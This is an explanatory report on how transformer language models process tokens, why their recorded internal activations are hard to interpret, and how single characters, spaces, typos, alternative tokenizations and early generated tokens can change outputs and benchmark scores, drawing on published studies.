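# Why single input tokens can change what a deep model does, and why its internal state is hard to read

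## What happens inside a model when it reads a sequence of tokens?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed list of words and word fragments is to come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. They are hard to check or repair partly because changing a single word, or even a space, in the input can change the output. Another difficulty is that the numbers the network computes along the way have no labels, although anyone with a copy of the model can print them all. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these numbers, and its researchers disagree rather sharply about how much a person can learn by looking at them directly.

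Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), is a good example because researchers can download it and examine its internals. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama the fragment "Diagnostic services play an" and recorded what it predicted next.

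### From text to vectors

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, spaces or punctuation marks, and replaces each with an identification number. The network receives only these numbers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. As this example shows, the cuts need not fall where a linguist would put them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, with a token covering 3.94 characters of English on average. A typing error or a doubled space that a human reader would skip over can therefore change the series of numbers the network receives.

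The model then uses each identification number to look up one row of a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers learned in training. At this point, the vector for "an" is the same in every sentence.

That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its result back in. Llama has 32 layers, and each makes two additions. Writing x for the vector at one position:

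- x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)
- x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each layer adds to the vector without overwriting it, so a later layer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. The final vector is therefore an exact sum of 65 pieces: the embedding, 32 contributions from attention and 32 from the MLP blocks. (Each block first rescales its input, but that matters little here.)

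### Attention and neurons

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer of Llama has 32 attention heads. At the position of "an", a head computes a score for every position up to and including its own by multiplying a "query" vector made from the current position with a "key" vector made from the position being scored. Llama rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the scores also reflect word order. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream at "an". After a few layers, the vector at "an" has changed from the general one in the table to one that includes information from "services" and "play".

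A mask prevents any position from drawing on later ones. Only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the model makes its prediction from there. Because of the mask, swapping one token for another can change only the vectors at that position and later ones.

The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block), which works on one position at a time. It expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, passes them through a non-linear function, and compresses the result back to 4,096. The 14,336 units in the middle are the layer's *neurons*. An *activation* is the value that a neuron, or any other part of the network, takes for a particular input. For example, the value of neuron 13390 in layer 8 at the word "an" in this fragment is an activation.

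What a neuron does to the residual stream is easy to write down. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, express the output of an MLP block as a sum,

MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n₁₄₃₃₆w₁₄₃₃₆,

where each n is a neuron's activation and each w is a fixed vector belonging to that neuron. The input weights of a neuron work as a pattern detector, and the activation sets how much of its output vector goes into the stream. Llama uses a "gated" variant, in which two input patterns are multiplied together to give n. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accordingly defines a neuron in such models as one coordinate of the vector that enters the final, compressing step.

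### From vectors to the next token

After layer 32, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix to get 128,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then token i has probability e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^zⱼ over all tokens j. For "Diagnostic services play an", Shilov and colleagues report that "essential" is the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.75.

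Only differences between logits count, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the first choice leads the second by 2, it is about 7.4 times as probable; if it leads by 0.1, the ratio is only 1.1. This lead is the logit margin, and it indicates how hard something would have to push to change the model's first choice. (Yavuz measures the margin between the correct answer and one chosen alternative, which need not be the runner-up.)

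The software around the model now picks a token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one, here "essential". Under sampling, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in four continues with another word. With greedy decoding, a shift in the probabilities has no visible effect unless a different token becomes the most probable. Sampling can produce different texts from identical inputs, so a tester who changes a token and sees a new answer cannot yet tell whether the change caused it.

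The software adds the chosen token to the input and runs the model again on "Diagnostic services play an essential". Because of the mask, the vectors at the old positions do not change, so the software can store what it needs from them and compute only the new position. This repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Each chosen token becomes input to all later choices, so changing one word can change all the text that follows.

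### One vector for everything, or one for each position

Before transformers, the usual network for text was the recurrent network. It reads the tokens in order and updates a hidden state h at each step, using the previous state and the new token: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Everything the network retains about the earlier text has to fit into this one fixed-size state. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a recurrent network reading a novel must compress or overwrite the early chapters to make room for the later ones.

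A transformer keeps a state for every position at every layer, so its memory of a prompt grows with the prompt, and distance between tokens matters less than in a recurrent network. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first token's influence on a recurrent network's last state must persist through 999 successive updates. In a transformer, any attention head at the last position can draw on the first position in a single step. In the formal comparison by Vaswani and colleagues, the longest path between two positions grows in proportion to the length of the text in a recurrent layer and stays constant in a self-attention layer. They wanted short paths because these make long-range connections easier to learn. Short paths also give a stray token near the beginning of a long prompt a direct route to the output.

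Moving from a recurrent network to a transformer makes inspection easier in one way and harder in another. A recurrent network keeps all its information mixed together in one place. A transformer keeps the positions separate, but what it has computed about "services" may be stored at the position of "services", "play" or "an", and in any of 32 layers.

### How many numbers there are

The size of this state follows from a few published dimensions. Meta's report lists 32 layers and a feed-forward dimension of 14,336 for the 8B model, which gives 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same total for Llama 3.1 8B, and Shilov and colleagues count 86,016 neurons in six layers, which is also 14,336 per layer.

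Every neuron takes a new value at every position. The table extends the count to a 1,000-token prompt (roughly 3,900 characters of English) and adds two other kinds of number that researchers often record.

| Quantity in Llama-3.1-8B | Calculation | Total for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron activations | 32 layers × 14,336 neurons × 1,000 positions | 458,752,000 |
| Residual stream entries | 33 states (the embedding and the output of each layer) × 4,096 × 1,000 positions | 135,168,000 |
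| Attention weights | 32 layers × 32 heads × 500,500 permitted pairs of positions | 512,512,000 |

That makes about 1.1 billion numbers for a page or so of text, from a model that is small by current standards. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons each, or nearly 2.3 million neuron activations per token.

Neuron counts in the literature sometimes differ because authors use "neuron" for different things. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the same Llama model as having 33 layers of 4,096 neurons, which are the entries of the residual stream. In this report, "neuron" always means an MLP unit.

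### Why a complete record is not an explanation

An interpretability researcher can save all 1.1 billion values with a few lines of code and no measurement error, and knows every arithmetic operation that connects them. A neuroscientist, by contrast, can measure only a small fraction of the cells in a living brain. Keller and Eisenmann stress how odd it is that people understand the hardware, the algorithm and the training objective, yet still fail to predict what the finished model can do.

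In ordinary software, a programmer creates a variable for a purpose and usually gives it a name that states the purpose, but nobody assigns a purpose to a neuron in a language model. The model's weights start out as random numbers. The training program gives the network a piece of text, compares its prediction with the token that actually followed, and shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction would have made that token more probable. Llama 3.1 8B was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens. The procedure favours whatever improves prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

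Neuron 13390 in layer 8 is an example. The only information about it in Meta's documentation is that layer 8 has 14,336 neurons. Shilov and colleagues ran ten million prompts through the network and then interfered with it, and found that the neuron belongs to a group of six that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They could not have learned this from the neuron's value on a single prompt.

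The residual stream is even harder to read, because nothing in the design gives any single entry a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the stream, turning all 4,096 axes together, and adjust the weights around it to match without changing the model's behaviour. Two models could therefore give identical answers to every question while holding entirely different values in entry 7 of the stream.

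Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. This standard is demanding but sensible. A full recording lets a researcher replay the run that produced "essential", but it isn't enough by itself to predict what the model will do with the next prompt.

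### Words for what might be in the numbers

To make predictions from recorded activations, researchers need to describe what the activations might represent and test that description. A *feature* is a property of the input or upcoming output that the network represents. For example, "this text is French" and "the next word should begin with a vowel" could both be features. Researchers can measure activations directly, but they have to hypothesize which features those activations represent.

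A *direction* is a fixed pattern across many activations along which a feature may be stored. If a residual stream had only three entries, the pattern for French might be (2, −1, 2). We measure how strongly a state points in this direction by multiplying the state and the pattern entry by entry and adding the products. The state (4, 1, 3) scores 8 − 1 + 6 = 13, and the state (1, 4, 0) scores 2 − 4 + 0 = −2. The combination of entries represents French, rather than any single entry. A single neuron is the special case where the pattern has only one nonzero entry. Under the superposition hypothesis, directions can overlap, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions.

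*Ablation* tests such ideas by removing a component and seeing what changes. When Shilov and colleagues set the six "an" neurons to zero, the top prediction for "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial" (probability 0.33), making the ungrammatical "an crucial" the most likely continuation. But setting a neuron to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, for example if the neuron's value is about 2.5 on every prompt. Yavuz therefore distinguishes zero ablation from mean ablation, which inserts the neuron's average over other prompts, and from resampling, which inserts its value from a different prompt. In activation patching, the researcher chooses the source prompt deliberately to test whether the output changes in line with the inserted value.

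An ablation may change the probabilities of other tokens without changing which token is most likely, so a comparison has to cover the whole distribution, as *KL divergence* does. For an original distribution P and a changed distribution Q, it is the sum, over all tokens, of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the two are identical. If P gives two tokens 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51 with natural logarithms. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons produced a median KL divergence of 4.99, whereas removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. When Shilov and colleagues instead kept only those six and four "always on" neurons, and removed all the others in the same six layers, the median was 0.053. "Always on" neurons are ones that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of prompts. If the original model were certain of its next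 token, a divergence of 4.99 would mean that the token's probability had fallen to 0.7 per cent, and a divergence of 0.053 would mean that it had fallen to 95 per cent.

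## How much can one token change what a model says?

Tests of language models often give a few worked examples, usually separated by line breaks, before the real question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators in otherwise identical prompts: the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols such as "!", "#" and "&". On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with questions from history to mathematics, Google's Gemma-2-9B got 60.2 per cent right when the separator was "!" and 30.8 per cent when it was "?". Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

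The experiment also included ARC-Challenge (science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table shows each model's lowest and highest accuracy across the 30 separators, in per cent.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 to 52.0 | 41.9 to 47.7 | 22.3 to 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 to 60.2 | 59.2 to 69.7 | 65.0 to 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 to 65.0 | 47.0 to 48.8 | 77.6 to 82.6 |
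| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2 to 80.2 | 67.2 to 69.8 | 35.0 to 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 to 78.6 | not tested | not tested |

(For Qwen on MMLU, the paper's summary gives 41.5 as the lowest score, but its full results include 40.1 for the dollar sign.)

Larger models were not reliably steadier. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's scores varied less than the smaller Llama's on ARC-Challenge, but on CommonsenseQA they ranged over 40 points.

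These ranges compare the best and worst of 30 tries, so they overstate the effect of a typical change of separator. Gemma scored between 79.0 and 81.4 on CommonsenseQA with 29 of the separators, and 65.0 with "?". GPT-4o scored at least 61 on MMLU with every separator except ":" and "?". The standard deviation on MMLU was between 4 and 9 points for all five models, which is still a lot for a character unrelated to the questions. The experiment also changes several tokens at once, because the separator recurs between the examples.

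In the full MMLU results, a tester who gives the three small models the same separator can put Qwen or Gemma in the lead, but not Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen comes first with 25 of the 30 separators, and Gemma with the other five ("#", "&", ";", the dollar sign and the line break). Switching all three models from "!" to a line break, for example, swaps Qwen and Gemma. Llama can lead only if the models get different separators, such as a line break for Llama, "#" for Qwen and "?" for Gemma. These results only partly support the claim by Su and colleagues that a tester can put any model in the lead by choosing the separator.

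One remedy is to add a line to the prompt that names the separator. This raised the average score across all separators in each of the nine combinations of model and benchmark that Su and colleagues tried. Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 49.7 to 63.9, and Llama-3.1-8B's on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9 to 57.8. But the extra line didn't reliably make the models less sensitive to the choice of separator. The gap between the best and worst separator narrowed in only five of the nine combinations, and for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA it grew from 29 points to 46.

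Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B (trained it further on example conversations) with randomly varied separators and found no consistent benefit over ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of separator had little effect on either version. MMLU scores ranged from 57.0 to 58.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and from 54.3 to 56.5 after fine-tuning with varied separators. Both versions beat the larger Llama-3.1-8B's best score in the main experiment, so much of the 8B model's difficulty may come from how this test presents its questions.

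On a simpler task, looking up an entry in a list within the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 per cent depending on the separator. The importance score for the entry it needed was 25 per cent higher with line breaks than with spaces, which hints at the cause.

### Older and newer models

Researchers already knew that formatting matters. Su and colleagues cite 2023 work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who varied only the formatting of prompts and saw accuracy differ by up to 76 percentage points on tasks from the SuperNatural-Instructions collection. That figure is a maximum from an earlier generation of models, so it is a poor guide to what users typically see today.

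Newer models still have this problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) covers GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Typing errors and changes in spacing lowered even the largest models' accuracy by several points. Claude's accuracy fell about as much as that of the open-weight models, although padding the prompt lowered it only slightly. GPT-5, running in its minimal thinking mode, had the largest absolute drops despite a high starting score.

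*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports GPT-5.4's accuracy on prompts with typing errors at a rate of 0.1. Keyboard slips lowered accuracy from 95 to 79 per cent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but only from 97 to 93 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With another kind of typo, accuracy fell to 82 per cent on GSM8K but rose by three points on a third benchmark. Keyboard slips lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, and by about 9 in standard mode. Each task had only 100 questions, so a shift of a few points could be chance. At that error rate a prompt presumably contains many typos, so the results are better evidence about messy typing than about one stray token.

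### Different words, different answers and different scores

Changing a prompt may change a model's wording (from "Paris" to "The capital is Paris"), its answer to a particular question, or its average score on a benchmark. These changes don't always occur together, though people often treat them as the same finding. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a new prompt turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. The average is still 80, although a fifth of the questions have changed. The average can also fall while every answer stays correct, if the scoring program accepts only "Paris" and the model starts writing full sentences.

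Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring of this sort explains much of the sensitivity that others had reported. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in the wording of the instructions and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. They then scored the results in two ways. The first method, the usual shortcut for multiple-choice questions, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and counts the most probable one as its answer, regardless of what the model would write. In the second, another language model reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judges whether the reply means the same as the correct answer.

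With the scoring shortcut, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25 and 90 per cent on ARC-Challenge, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent formulas, both methods gave correlations of about 0.96. This suggests that crude scoring programs cause the instability, and that a careful one can do as well as a judge.

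The objection applies to the separator experiment, because Su and colleagues also scored the open models by the probabilities of the options. If a separator makes a model more likely to begin with "The answer is", the probabilities of the bare letters become weak evidence of what it would have answered. They could not get these probabilities for GPT-4o, so they used a program to extract the chosen letter from its written reply. The first version misread replies, and they had to write another. Some of GPT-4o's drop to 33 per cent could therefore come from extraction errors. Su and colleagues did not rescore their results with a judge, so the size of this effect is unknown.

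However, Hua and colleagues' own data show that a model's average score can stay steady across templates while its individual answers change. They had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with every question asked under all 12 templates. On 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which they take as evidence of robustness. On the other 27 per cent, the choice of template decided whether the model was right. That share was 12 per cent on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which has very hard science questions. Random sampling can't explain this, since they used greedy decoding throughout. Agreement across 12 templates is a strict standard, and the templates change whole sentences rather than single tokens. But for anyone who relies on a model for a single answer, the 27 per cent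 matters more than the stable average.

### Extra spaces

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) tested whether extra spaces in the input change the documents written by Khanmigo, an assistant from the education company Khan Academy. Khanmigo can draft an individualized education program, a legally binding plan that American schools write for a child who needs special education. The teacher fills in a form with four fields. Hardy added up to two spaces before or after the text in three of these fields and left the words unchanged. Khanmigo returned identical documents when given the same input twice, so it was probably using greedy decoding or something close to it. When the extra spaces were added, it wrote different plans.

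Hardy generated 81 plans in July 2024 and kept 69 distinct ones after discarding duplicates and six plans that were about sixth-grade reading, although the form read "third grade math class". The demonstration covers only one product from 2024, and Hardy did not grade the plans for accuracy, so most of the variants may have been equally good or equally poor. It still shows that a change no reader would notice can alter an entire document and occasionally its subject.

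The form also described the child as Black, Hispanic or White, and Hardy compared the versions to measure the effect of that one word. Small-group or one-to-one teaching appeared in 28 per cent of the plans for Black children and 81 per cent of those for White children. Comparing only two plans could not have shown that the word had this effect, because an extra space might have changed the plan in the same way.

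### The same text in different tokens

An extra space changes both the text and how the tokenizer splits it. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, separate these two changes by keeping every character and changing only the split. A model's vocabulary may contain "probable" as one token and also "prob" and "able", so the same word can reach the network as one number or as two. The standard tokenizer always produces the same split. There is no obvious reason why a model trained only on standard splits should be able to handle any others.

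Jain and colleagues gave programming problems to OLMo-2 7B, an open research model, and compared the vectors at the last position when the same text was split into tokens in standard and alternative ways. In most layers, the difference shrank substantially during training but never disappeared. In the final layer, it grew. The model had largely learned to treat the two versions as the same text, although no one had trained it to do so.

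Its answers followed the same pattern. They usually still addressed the task, but the model failed more often than with the standard split at every stage of training they examined. (The comparison isn't perfectly even, because they sampled at random from the standard prompt and decoded greedily from the others.) Failure rates for both kinds of prompt fell together, with a sharp drop when the model learned to follow instructions, so tolerance of unusual splits seems to come with general competence. The sensitivity can also help, as the model solved some problems only when the prompt had an unusual split. On programming problems, the model did better with typos than with unusual splits, at least at the rates Jain and colleagues chose. Correctly spelled text split in an unusual way can apparently be harder for a model than misspelled text split in the usual way.

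*Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that the performance of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 benchmarks generally declined as text was split into smaller pieces, down to one character per token. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that tolerance of these alternative splits varies with the language of the text, so results from English prompts may not carry over to other languages.

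### Tokens the model wrote itself

Each token a model generates becomes part of its input, so a token picked early in an answer can have the same kind of effect as a change to the prompt. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the tokens at which a different choice could have led to a different answer.

The researchers first had GPT-3.5 write one answer by greedy decoding. At every position in that answer, they listed up to ten tokens that had at least a 5 per cent chance of coming next. They substituted each of these tokens in turn, had the model finish the text 30 times, and used a second model to extract the final answers. From these, they estimated how likely each final answer still was at each position.

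Suppose a model can produce one of two tokens at some position. The first has a probability of 0.7 and leads to answer A in 90 per cent of continuations, while the second has a probability of 0.3 and leads to A in 20 per cent. Before either token is sampled, the chance of A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Sampling the first token raises that chance to 0.90, and sampling the second lowers it to 0.20. A *forking token* is one that changes the chance by a large amount. Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to distinguish abrupt changes from gradual drift.

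They applied the method to about 30 items from each of seven tasks. At least one abrupt change occurred in 63 per cent of items that required the model to join the last letters of four names, 43 per cent of MMLU items, and between 27 and 32 per cent of items in two sets of mathematics problems and a set of multi-step factual questions. The share was 7 per cent for short stories and zero for a simple coin-flipping puzzle.

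Some forks occur where a reader would expect them. When the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. There the model began to write "Mia Sara", and from then on it almost always gave the wrong answer. In a physics problem, the model had just written an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer. The next number had a 54 per cent chance of beginning with "9" and a 29 per cent chance of beginning with "8". The model wrote 9.8, and the chance of a correct answer fell sharply.

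Other forks occur at tokens that seem to carry no information. In a mathematics problem about electricity use, the likely answer depended on whether the model followed "weekly consumption" with an opening parenthesis or "by". The parenthesis only introduced a unit, "(kWh)", which the solution did not need. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start but had become unlikely partway through.

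Greedy decoding takes only one path, so Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely a model that samples its tokens is to finish an answer without hitting a fork, meaning a token that shifts the odds drastically, say from 50:50 to about 92:8. On average the chance was between 13 and 33 per cent, depending on the task. It was only 20 per cent even for the coin-flipping puzzle, which had no abrupt changes on the greedy path, because small risks at many positions add up.

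Thirty continuations per token give a noisy estimate. If the true chance of an answer is 50 per cent, the standard error is about 9 points, so the curve will jump about even where the true chance stays the same. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the resampling with 200 continuations per token, and with 1,000 for two questions. They used Llama-3-8B on 100 MMLU questions, and a reasoning model of the same size that they resampled once per sentence. The dataset totalled 1.77 billion tokens.

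Most of the fluctuation disappeared with more samples, shrinking almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, as pure sampling noise should. At 200 samples, estimates from separate runs differed by 0.045 on average, practically the same as the 0.044 measured within a single run. The curves became flat or drifted slowly over long stretches of text, but the sharp forks remained. In 21 questions, the largest forks moved at least a fifth of the total probability from some answers to others between neighbouring positions. In these tests, most tokens hardly affected the final answer, but a few largely determined it. Both models are small and the answers were short, so longer reasoning may behave differently.

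## Why does a small change sometimes grow and sometimes vanish?

Any edit to a text swaps, inserts or removes whole tokens, each with its own embedding, while a photograph can change by as little as one step of brightness in one pixel. In many vocabularies, "play" at the start of a line and " play" after a space are separate tokens. In a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, adding a space before the first word of a prompt can therefore replace all 4,096 numbers at that position.

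The distance between the old and new vectors depends on training. Embeddings start out random, and two random vectors with 4,096 entries are almost always close to perpendicular, which puts them about 1.4 times their own length apart. Training moves tokens that occur in similar contexts closer together, but nothing in the design places tokens near each other because they look alike to a reader. An extra space can also become a separate token, which shifts every later token by one position.

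The size of an edit to a prompt is thus a poor guide to how much it changes the network's internal state. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) made one to three small edits to prompts and measured how far the internal states of 11 models moved. In most cases, typos moved the states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing words with synonyms. Their explanation is that a typo breaks a word into different tokens, while paraphrasing with synonyms leaves most tokens in place. All 11 models are small, with at most four billion weights.

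### The margin and the gradient

Whether a jump in the embedding changes the next token depends on its direction and on the logit margin, the lead of the first choice over the second. If m is the margin and Δe is the change in the embedding, then to first order

Δm ≈ g₁Δe₁ + g₂Δe₂ + … + g₄₀₉₆Δe₄₀₉₆.

Here g is the gradient: gᵢ is the rate at which the margin changes as entry i of the embedding increases. (Some methods for explaining a model's output start from the same gradient.)

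Suppose an embedding had only three entries and the gradient were (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). The change (−0.4, 0.1, 0.2) would lower the margin by 0.2. The change (0.2, 0.5, 0) is longer but would leave the margin unchanged, because 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0. A large change can vanish if it points in a direction that doesn't affect the model's choice.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible and the first leads by 0.1 in logits, which gives them probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475. A shift of 0.2 against the first token changes its lead to −0.1 and swaps the two probabilities, so greedy decoding picks the second token. The distribution barely changes, with a KL divergence of 0.005, and a model that samples would pick the first token only five percentage points less often. If the lead were 2, the same shift would lower the first token's probability from 0.88 to 0.86, and greedy decoding would still pick it.

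The first-order formula is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is not a small change. An experiment in *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They replaced up to 30 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia passages using HotFlip, an attack that ranks possible replacements for a token by the damage the gradient predicts. They then recorded GPT-2's negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. Higher values mean worse predictions.

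The value was 3.9 on clean text and 8.5 with random replacements. Using the gradient's top-ranked replacement each time gave 8.9, only slightly higher than random. When the attack instead ran the model on the 50 top-ranked candidates and kept the most harmful, the value rose to 11.0. This is weak evidence that the gradient helps, because the worst of 50 random tokens would also do more harm than a single random one, and Chan and colleagues did not run that comparison. The attack also skips a position if no candidate raises the score, so the runs may differ in their number of edits. For whole-token swaps, the first-order formula explains why some changes matter more than others, but it predicts only crudely which ones will.

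### Why long answers diverge

Since generated tokens are fed back into the model, one flip is enough to make two answers diverge. Suppose that an edit to the prompt gives each of the 200 tokens in an answer an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping. The chance that at least one flips is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. It is about 18 per cent for a 20-token answer and practically 100 per cent for a 2,000-token answer.

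The calculation assumes that flips are independent, which is a simplification. If they always occurred together in the same few answers, the chance of seeing any in an answer would be only 1 per cent, even with the same risk per token. That risk probably also varies, since only some positions have close margins. The calculation also counts any change in wording. Bigelow and colleagues found that most tokens hardly affect the final answer, so many flips would be harmless.

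Some indirect evidence suggests that damage builds up as a model's answer gets longer. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) inserted small trained add-ons into selected layers of several models to help them handle typing errors. Add-ons in badly chosen layers clearly hurt performance on mathematics problems, where the model writes out its reasoning, but did much less harm on multiple-choice questions. This fits with errors compounding over a long answer, although the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

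### Multiplying over steps and layers

Changes also grow or shrink before the model has written anything. The clearest case is the recurrent network, which updates a single state token by token. The Jacobian of a step is the table of rates at which each entry of the new state changes with each entry of the old one. By the chain rule, the product of 50 Jacobians gives the effect of a small change in the first state on the state 50 steps later. If each step multiplies the size of the change by 1.1, it ends up 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as large, and if each step multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.5% of it remains.

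Researchers first studied this product because it makes recurrent networks hard to train, since the training signal travels back through the same Jacobians. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, explained that a recurrent network must damp small disturbances to hold on to information reliably in the presence of noise, but the signal from distant inputs then fades too, so the network can hardly learn from them. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the Difficulty of Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out when the product can explode and proposed capping the length of the gradient during training. The cap keeps the weight updates small, but the effect of an edit to the text can still grow from step to step in the trained network.

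In a transformer, the multiplication runs over layers instead of tokens, and the residual stream moderates its effect. Each block adds its result to its input, so the Jacobian of a step is the identity (which leaves a change as it is) plus the block's own contribution. Llama-3.1-8B makes 64 such additions. If each one enlarged a change by 1 per cent, the change would end up 1.9 times as large, and if each one reduced it by 1 per cent, about half would remain. At 10 per cent growth per addition, the factor would be about 446, so the residual stream helps only while the individual contributions stay small.

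Attention can make a small change large. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no such constant if its inputs can be of any size.

How much an attention head amplifies a small change depends on the input, which sets both how sharply the attention weights shift and how different the values are. These two effects multiply. In a toy example, a head at one position has query q and attends to two other positions, one with key and value a and the other with key and value −a. The softmax weights then give an output of a × tanh(qa), which changes at a rate of about a² when q is near zero. Raising q from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to about 1 if a = 10, and to about 76 if a = 100.

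Kim and colleagues also designed a variant that scores positions by distance, and it does have a finite constant. Their result doesn't mean ordinary transformers are unstable in practice, because transformers rescale each vector before attention, which limits its size, and K is finite on a limited range of inputs. But K can be very large, and it describes the worst possible pair of inputs, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical typo.

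### Some tasks require sensitivity

A useful model must respond to some small changes, since adding "not" to a question should reverse the answer. Theorists measure this requirement using functions that take a string of bits (zeros and ones) and return a single bit. The *sensitivity* of such a function at a given input is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the result, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs.

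The majority function, for example, returns whichever bit is more common. Its sensitivity at 11100 is 3, because flipping any of the ones makes zeros the majority. At 11110 it is 0, because no single flip changes the majority. The average sensitivity over all five-bit strings is just under 2. Parity returns 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Every flip changes the result, so its sensitivity is 5 for every five-bit string and n for every n-bit string, the highest value possible.

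Transformer weights that compute parity exist, but they are hard to find by training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes this to the shape of the loss landscape. Attention takes weighted averages, so when a head spreads its attention over n positions, one bit contributes about 1/n of the result. For that bit to reverse the output, as parity requires, later steps must magnify a tiny difference. A slight change to weights that do this for every position destroys the function, and the problem worsens as the input grows. These solutions are isolated points, so gradient descent is unlikely to reach them and tends to settle on less sensitive functions.

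Writing out intermediate steps removes the obstacle. If the model writes down the running parity after each bit, every new step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input. But because parity is so sensitive, an error carries forward until a second error cancels it. With an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each of 200 steps, the final parity is right only 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

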